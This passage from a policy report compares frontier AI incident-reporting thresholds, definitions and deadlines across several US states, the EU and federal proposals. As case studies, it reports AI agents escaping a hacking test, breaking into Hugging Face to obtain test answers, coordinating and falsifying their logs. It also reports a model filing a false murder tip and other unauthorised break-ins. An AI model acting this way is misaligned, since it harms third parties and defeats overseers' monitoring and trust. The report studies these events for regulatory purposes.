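New York and Illinois, whose laws largely follow California's, also use a revenue line of $500 million.

The three tiers come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below. Large developers must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The figures for Anthropic's draft come from a policy framework the company published in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the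 draft as putting that framework into legal form.

The two federal proposals combine revenue and spending differently. Anthropic's draft covers developers that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, while the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both. A company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research and sells nothing would therefore meet Anthropic's financial test but would not be "large" under the FRONTIER Act. It would still have to report incidents under the FRONTIER Act, because that duty depends only on compute. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that meets neither financial threshold has no duty to report anything.

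### Estimating training compute

Developers and outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

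| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| An invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Using the full number would give 6 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times the correct figure, and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

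The formula also covers only the main training run. California counts later fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) as well. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The law covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to exceed the threshold. A developer that decides later to add training could become covered without starting a new model.

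The third model in the table is invented because the companies with the largest models generally don't publish these figures, so outside analysts have to estimate them. California may therefore not know whether a developer close to the threshold is covered, even though the developer does. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and it expected other major developers to follow soon.

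### How California arrived at $500 million

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

In early July 2025 its successor, SB 53, set its threshold by compute alone. Any developer above 10^26 operations was a "large developer", whatever its revenue, and only large developers had to report incidents. That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described an amendment that, to avoid burdening start-ups, would also require annual revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had recently suggested that figure in its own proposal.

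The committee justified the second condition, a test of company size, by citing the governor's expert report, which had said that compute works best as an easy first filter. The condition fixed a weakness of relying on compute alone, but the same report had advised against general tests of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models.

In September the bill's author raised the threshold to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee doesn't explain why $500 million in particular was chosen, or estimate how many developers, or how much of the risk, the new threshold would leave out. The change looks like a political compromise, much like the rise in the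 EU's threshold for sustainability reporting.

The September amendments also split developers into two tiers and gave the duty to report incidents to both. Raising the revenue test therefore affected incident reporting in an unexpected way:

| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July version, as amended | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duty to report incidents | Must report, but faces no fine |
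| $300 million | Must report and could be fined | Must report, but faces no fine |
| $2 billion | Must report and could be fined | Must report and can be fined |

The higher figure helped the developer with $300 million in revenue most. That developer avoids fines and does not have to publish a framework or provide summaries of internal risk, though it must still publish a basic report about each new frontier model. The developer with $50 million has a duty it would not have had in July. If a mandatory regime is defined as a legal duty backed by a penalty, California has one only for large frontier developers.

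The amendments also narrowed which incidents must be reported. The July version required large developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models. The final law requires reports only for incidents involving their frontier models and encourages reports about the others. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a small, cheap model with 10^24 operations, and a loss of control over it causes a death. The company is a large frontier developer because of its other models, but it doesn't have to report this incident to the state's emergency office.

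Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the revenue test. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. In their letter, they wrongly treated $500 million in revenue as a condition for the whole law, although it doesn't apply to incident reports. Their argument is fair for the other duties, but large technology companies also have a commercial reason to want small rivals covered. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 also fell below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under the law.

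### Who can change the definitions

The July version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not extend the term to less wealthy developers or those well behind the frontier. The final law omits this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can change them.

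The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and in other countries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also treats the question of which companies to cover as unsettled in California.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results, training data or number of business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it should consider.

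The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. These two provisions conflict, because greater efficiency lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take only about 1.3 × 10^25 in four years, and the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models.

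Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the leading developers, since they use more computing power each year. California seems to have this aim, as it instructed its Department of Technology that the definition should apply to models "at the frontier". There is more reason to tie a law on incident reports to a fixed level of danger. A model that can help someone break into a power station doesn't become harmless because a better one exists, although defences against it may improve. The Under Secretary should therefore be able to raise or lower the threshold.

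### Five developers

The five invented companies below illustrate how these tests differ. All of them operate in California, and all except the laboratory have released a model in Europe.

| Developer | Training compute of its largest model | AI revenue a year | AI spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion |
| A small firm that distils a larger model | 9 × 10^23 | $20 million | $10 million |
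| A firm that uses most of its computing power to run its model | 3.6 × 10^25 | $900 million | $600 million |
| A publisher of open-weight models | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 million | $400 million |
| A retailer's AI subsidiary | 1.2 × 10^26 | $5 million | $300 million |

The retailer itself sells $40 billion of goods a year. Baker Botts gives no figure for what Anthropic counts as a very large model, so the next table uses an assumed 10^26 operations.

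| Developer | EU | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Not before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilling firm | No | No | No | No |
| Firm that computes at use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open-weight publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retailer's subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A revenue test alone would miss the laboratory, even though it may have one of the most capable models in the world. California's compute test requires the laboratory to report incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework, and the state cannot fine it for failing to report. Anthropic's draft handles this case best because its spending test subjects the laboratory to the full set of duties. The EU's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a laboratory that only uses its models internally does not have to report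 there.

**The distilling firm.** Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger model's answers. This firm trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by another developer's model. The EU also counts the computing power used to generate training data. If the larger model uses 500 billion parameters per token, generating the data takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training the small model brings the total to 5.9 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold.

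A law could also count the compute used to train the larger model, but then anyone who trained a small model on its answers would be above the threshold, including students and hobbyists. It seems better to accept that compute thresholds miss distilled models and to let a regulator designate the few that turn out to be dangerous, as the EU can.

**The firm that relies on computing power after training.** Developers can get better answers from a model by running it for longer on a problem or by running many copies at once. This uses computing power after training, which none of these tests counts. If the firm's model uses 200 billion parameters and writes a trillion tokens a day, running it takes 4 × 10^23 operations daily. This matches the computing power used in training after 90 days and reaches 10^26 operations after 250 days, but the firm still has no duty to report in California. Only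 the EU covers it, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

The **open-weight publisher** releases models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It meets three of the four tests, but it can't report incidents it doesn't know about. California's duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, and the publisher may never learn how others use its models.

Other companies can also modify an open-weight model. The trade groups asked California to state that the original developer is not responsible for a model that unconnected companies have substantially changed, but the final law doesn't. The company that makes the changes probably doesn't have to report. To count as a frontier developer, it must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and adapting a finished model takes far less than training one.

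**The retailer's subsidiary.** California adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so the retailer's sales make its small AI subsidiary a large frontier developer. This stops a rich group from avoiding the heaviest duties by putting its AI work in a company with no revenue. It also imposes those duties on a small lab because of its parent's retail sales, which is one reason the governor's experts distrusted general tests of company size. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates too, but its spending test leaves the subsidiary in the lowest tier because the group spends only $900 million on AI over three years.

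California counts a developer's affiliates toward the revenue threshold but not the compute threshold. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold, but each company could claim that it used less than that. A court would probably reject this argument because it must interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes, but the department could still recommend closing the gap by combining the computing power used by companies in the same group.

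Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a more general worry that companies will stay just below the compute or revenue threshold. Incident reporting gives developers little reason to stay below the revenue threshold, because those below it still have to send reports. They have more reason to stay just below the compute threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, since this removes every duty and may reduce capability only slightly. Too few developers are near the compute threshold for anyone to detect this by checking whether they cluster just below it.

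### The case for compute tests

Compute tests allow an early estimate. Their supporters also point out that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the tests focus on the companies most likely to encounter a new danger first. Few companies can afford such runs, so few have to report. A data centre's owner can also, in principle, confirm how much computing power a customer used.

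The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor guide to risk. The Carnegie Endowment cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet of these models, only DeepSeek's were below California's compute threshold.

Defenders can reply that a threshold only has to identify developers whose reports would be useful, which is easier than ranking developers by risk. The EU's approach suits this purpose because the compute threshold decides most cases and the Commission can add developers it misses. However, a developer below the threshold can't be sure that it will stay exempt. California's formula avoids this uncertainty, but the state has no quick way to add a dangerous model that the formula misses.

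### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers should regulate the company instead of the model. They propose a trigger such as yearly spending of around $1 billion on AI research and development. In their view, compute thresholds go out of date quickly as training methods change, and many of the important risks come from how a company works as a whole, because its security, testing and internal use of unreleased models affect every model it has.

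The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted during a test in 2026 support this argument. A better-isolated test would have prevented them, whichever model the company was testing. Under a company-based rule, it would not matter whether training that model took more than 10^26 operations. The July version of SB 53 was partly company-based, because it used compute to identify the company and then covered all its foundation models.

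A spending test also covers a company that does its heavy computing when running models rather than training them, provided that the law counts the cost of running them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending, which lists development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, doesn't clearly include that cost. The bill counts the listed spending however the company treats it in its accounts, which prevents one easy form of avoidance. But because security and evaluation count, a developer just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by testing its models more thoroughly. The sums are probably too small to influence many companies, and lawmakers could leave those two items out.

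Critics of company-based tests reply that a developer that spends little can still build a powerful model. DeepSeek said the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost under $6 million, though that figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. The open-weight publisher in the example spends $400 million a year and has trained a model with well over 10^26 operations, but neither Anthropic's draft nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it.

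Lawmakers can combine tests. Anthropic's draft requires a developer to meet both a model test and a money test, and only the laboratory does. If either test were enough, four of the five developers would have to report. This wider rule would need to be limited to companies that train general-purpose models, since a chipmaker or a consultancy can also earn $500 million a year from AI. The wider rule seems justified for incident reports, because a developer that has no incidents has nothing to file. A narrower test is more reasonable for audits and published frameworks, which cost money every year.

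### Dangerous agents built on small models

Neither approach covers dangers that come from outside the large developers. Suppose three people download an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train and make it into an AI agent by connecting it to software that lets it take actions. They give it hacking tools and leave it running, and it breaks into a clinic's computers and deletes patient records. The three people trained nothing, and the model's publisher is below every compute threshold, so no size test in these four laws and proposals requires anyone to report the break-in.

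Newsom raised this kind of problem in his 2024 veto message. SB 53's opening findings also acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Supporters of size tests can answer that large developers usually build models with new capabilities first, so their reports give warning of what smaller models will do later. This is a good reason to start with large developers, but the warning period may be short. Efficiency gains shorten it, and distillation can shorten it further by letting a small firm copy some of a new model's abilities soon after its release. A report about a frontier model also contains little information about how people combine small models with dangerous tools.

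Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover the model in this example would be a poor solution. It would bring in many more developers, including some with no staff to handle reports. The people who ran the agent would still have no duty to report, whatever threshold lawmakers chose, because they didn't train the model.

A reporting duty on whoever operates an agent that causes serious harm, whatever the operator's size, would fit the case better. Like other duties triggered by events, it would be weak because many small operators would not know about it and malicious ones would ignore it. The clinic is more likely to report. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the emergency office has to review only reports from frontier developers. The state therefore depends on voluntary reports about agents built on small models, and its officials do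 not have to read them.

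## Which AI events must be reported, and how quickly

Even a developer that meets every size test has to report only certain events. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but they noted that there was still no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have chosen narrower definitions, under which a developer usually has to report an event only after it has harmed someone or something.

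### California, New York and Illinois

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
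- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

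Under these definitions, a developer must report some minor injuries but may not have to report some mass killings. If a developer loses control of a model that is running a robot arm, and the arm breaks a technician's finger, the developer must report it, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity. If a user follows a model's expert advice, makes a nerve agent and kills ten people, the developer may not have to report it. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model deceived no one, so only the second category could apply, and ten deaths are well short of its threshold of 50. An official could argue that the risk of mass killing materialised when the user released the poison, even though fewer people died than might have, but the text is unclear on this point.

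Only the fourth category, deception, covers potential harm. It is also the only one with an exclusion for any kind of testing, so the third category still covers an agent that escapes from an evaluation and injures someone. Incidents involving internal use of a model also count, and the state's report form must ask whether an incident involved such use.

SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly than its reporting duty does. Under those protections, the theft of weights counts even if it damages only property, and the model can be any foundation model.

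The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four categories almost word for word. New York's definition was broader at first. Under the New York State Senate's 2025 text, a "safety incident" needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a frontier model acting autonomously could qualify. In 2026, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that text with a definition close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically.

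The states differ more on deadlines. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes two possible starting points, either a reasonable belief like the one in Illinois or a determination that an incident has occurred. The earlier presumably governs, because otherwise a developer could delay the deadline by putting off its determination.

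If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and Illinois require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar rule in New York.

The emergency deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it can exclude dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, when a warning could do the most good. Suppose an agent escapes and takes over the controls of a water treatment plant, but nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, the event isn't a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour duty doesn't apply. The developer would surely call someone anyway, and other laws might require it to.

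### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm doesn't have to affect 50 people or cost $1 billion. If a model wipes a factory's control systems and causes $20 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer probably has to report that in the EU but not in California. But the Act has no category for a model that deceives its developer and does no further harm.

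The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers that follow the code send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

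| Law | Is actual harm required? | Testing and internal use | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In three categories of four | Both count, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery |
| New York (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
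| EU | Yes | Less clear for models not yet on the market | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test (Mission Local, 2026). Nobody was injured. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

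At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three categories that require harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this caused no death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed ways to cause a catastrophe, but this one fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

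The deception category is harder to dismiss, because agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to defeat its monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The exception is therefore narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". Whether the incident had to be reported depends on whether the falsified logs demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents escaping, cooperating and hiding their tracks is some evidence of that, but a developer could reply that breaking into one company to cheat on a test shows little about a model's capacity to kill 50 people. Snow commented about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have had the evidence most relevant to this category.

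New York and Illinois had no reporting duty in force in July, so how their laws would apply is a matter of interpretation. Both would probably raise the same question about deception. If the answer were yes, the main difference from California would be the deadline. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If it also knew about the falsified logs by then, its report would have been due on 23 July in Illinois or New York and on 4 August in California.

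New York's repealed definition would have fitted the attack much better, since it required only evidence of increased risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had reasons to say so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but his claim is plausible because SB 1047's definition closely resembled New York's repealed one.

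OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack didn't obviously cause any of the four listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, the five-day limit for reporting a serious breach would have ended on 25 July if counted from 20 July.

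GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the attack to show that an event can reveal a serious safety failure without triggering a duty to report. It recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as events during training, evaluation and internal use.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The federal government has published a much broader definition, but it imposes no duty. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, which writes technical standards), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while training or evaluating AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directed agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident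 Response Practices*.

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, whether explicit or implicit, must define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent found a way out of its test environment but a monitor stopped it before it left, that would probably be a near miss.

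National Law Review (2026) distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face attack was both, because OpenAI's agents left their task and harmed another company's systems. An agent's unauthorised payment with a company's own money is a control incident but not a conventional cyberattack. Hoefer puts the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model in the same group, and notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

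The word "uninstructed" excludes many incidents. For example, if an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so the result isn't primarily a control incident. This makes sense for a regulator studying whether agents depart from their instructions on their own, but it is less helpful to victims, who lose their files either way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which could cover these cases.

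Because the federal definition doesn't require injury, it covers far more events than the state laws do. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a security company, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. Many would presumably count as control incidents.

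The guidance is voluntary. It asks developers to meet their legal reporting duties first and then share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. It suggests that these reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since an ordinary cybersecurity report may describe only the damage. It also asks developers to notify the people whose systems an agent compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the document recommends informing the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The guidance sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these steps.

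National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will nevertheless use the practices to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably. They may, but a prediction by lawyers who advise companies on compliance is not strong evidence.

California could give the practices some legal force more directly by accepting federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules, and Illinois has a similar power. But guidance without a fixed deadline would probably not be as strict as either state requires. Illinois also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits, which voluntary guidance can only recommend.

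### Three clocks in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from filling in forms. The website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

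Whether this was a control incident depends on the word "implicit" in the federal definition. The model broke no explicit rule about forms, but its operator surely didn't want it to invent evidence in a murder case. One could also argue that a message caught as spam wasn't "significant". California's law didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer.

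The case still best illustrates how reporting delays arise, because the police published all the relevant dates. As Hoefer points out, it involves several clocks. The first starts when the event happens, the second when the developer detects it, and the third when the developer tells someone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable", and detection accounts for almost nine-tenths of it.

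If California's deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. The police would have heard about the tip more than ten weeks after it arrived even if Anthropic had called them within an hour of its discovery.

In another case, much of the delay also came before the company detected the incident. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later, according to TechRadar. Fischer and Presta say the company had known for about a month by then, which implies that the breach went unnoticed for nearly two. OpenAI apologised for finishing its internal investigation before sharing anything. A deadline can shorten the delay after detection, particularly if the first report can be brief. California and Illinois ask for the incident's date,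 a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and they let the developer amend the report later.

It can be unclear when a developer detected an event. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but limited the outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July. A developer might receive an automatic alert on Monday, an engineer might read it on Thursday, and the lawyers might conclude two weeks later that the event must be reported. California's word "discovering" could refer to any of these moments. The "reasonable belief" test is better because the reporting period starts once the developer knows the facts, even if its lawyers are still deliberating.

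### Why counting from discovery rewards weak monitoring

A developer that never discovers an incident never misses a deadline counted from discovery. The rule can even make good monitoring a bad investment.

Suppose Harrow Labs, an invented developer, has ten agent escapes a year and must by law report any it finds. Its monitoring catches two. A better system would cost $1 million a year and catch eight. Catching an escape lets Harrow fix a fault, which is worth $300,000 to it, but each report costs it $500,000 in legal work and dealings with the regulator. Outsiders eventually expose 40% of the escapes Harrow misses, and it must then report those too.

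Without a reporting duty, catching six more escapes is worth $1.8 million, or $300,000 each, so the system pays for itself. Under the duty, Harrow spends $500,000 to report each escape it catches and an average of $200,000 on each one it misses. Catching an escape therefore adds $300,000 in reporting costs, which cancels the benefit of fixing the fault.

| Rule | Value to Harrow of catching one more escape | Yearly gain or loss from the better system |
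|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $300,000 | Gain of $800,000 |
| Duty counted from discovery | Nothing | Loss of $1 million |
| The same duty, plus a $1 million fine for each exposed escape that Harrow should have caught | $400,000 | Gain of $1.4 million |

Harrow complies with the second rule if it keeps its old system and promptly reports whatever it learns. It will also file fewer reports than a rival with better monitoring, so a regulator that judges safety by the number of reports will wrongly rank Harrow as the safer of the two. The example leaves out the chance that an undetected escape leads to a disaster, which gives real developers a further reason to look for escapes. But that chance existed before the duty to report, and the duty still makes looking less attractive.

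The fine in the last row corrects the incentive by counting time from when a developer knew or should have known about an incident. The FAA uses similar wording in the deadline for pilots to qualify for its penalty waiver. For AI developers, someone would have to decide what a competent monitoring system would have caught, which is difficult because most failures look obvious in hindsight. The federal guidance could supply a standard. It recommends monitoring an agent's actions, its software and its network traffic, testing the monitors themselves, and keeping time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter. A developer that had done all this and still missed an escape would have a good defence.

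A fixed deadline counted from the event, say 60 days, would be simpler but could discourage developers from reviewing old records, because a developer that found a 70-day-old incident would already be in breach. Anthropic found three earlier break-ins by its models when it reviewed past transcripts. A better rule would require developers to explain late detection, and would fine only those whose monitoring was inadequate or who delayed the report after finding the incident.

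The easiest improvement is for California's form to ask for the dates of the first alert and of discovery. The form has to record when an incident happened, and the state knows when the report arrived, but the law doesn't require the form to ask when the developer discovered the incident. Without those extra dates, officials looking at a case like Philadelphia's would see a delay of 81 days but couldn't tell whether the company was unaware of the incident for most of that time or knew and didn't report it. California's emergency office must publish anonymised, combined figures on incidents every year from 2027, and it could include the typical time to detection.

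Developers might give a date for the first alert that makes them look better, so officials would need some power to check the logs. Officials could also compare the developer's dates with the victims' dates, since victims sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did.

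## Designs for moving frontier AI reporting from voluntary to compulsory

California may soon widen its own reporting duty. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies published their recommendations in November. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as a response to dozens of cases in which models escaped from tests. The recommendations would require developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

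The wider definition would partly reverse a choice lawmakers made in 2025. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists a late amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The shorter deadline would probably matter less. In the Philadelphia case it would have saved a week at most, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip.

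None of this is binding until the Legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

### What the proposals would change

Researchers had already published several designs. Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid regime in 2024. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a regime for dangers to national security. GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026, after the summer's escapes.

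| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | Protection | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Organisations under a duty; volunteers; the public | Events the rules list, plus whatever others send | An independent outside body, such as an agency | None among the four main recommendations | An independent board looks for root causes |
| Ortega | Developers of frontier systems | Any event that weakens the developer's safety argument | A government agency, within 24 hours | None among the six main components | The agency contains the danger, investigates and can order changes across the industry |
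| GovAI | Frontier developers | Harm and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use | Existing state and EU authorities | A trial of safe harbours | Independent investigation; developers plan repairs and authorities check them |
| California's recommendations | Frontier developers | More kinds of incident than now | State agencies, within 48 hours for critical incidents | Wider protection for whistleblowers | Emergency shutdown orders, with a state investigation after each |

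The clinic whose records an agent deleted could use Dixon and Frase's third channel, which is for the public, since no developer had a duty to report that break-in. Dixon and Frase also want one authority to set minimum requirements that other bodies can adapt, because reports are hard to compare without them. The two main public databases of AI incidents both rely on press reports that people submit, but they classify harm differently, so researchers struggle to compare them. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) later proposed a standard set of contents for compulsory reports, which they also recommend for the other two channels. With a common format, officials could compare a developer's account of an event with the victim's.

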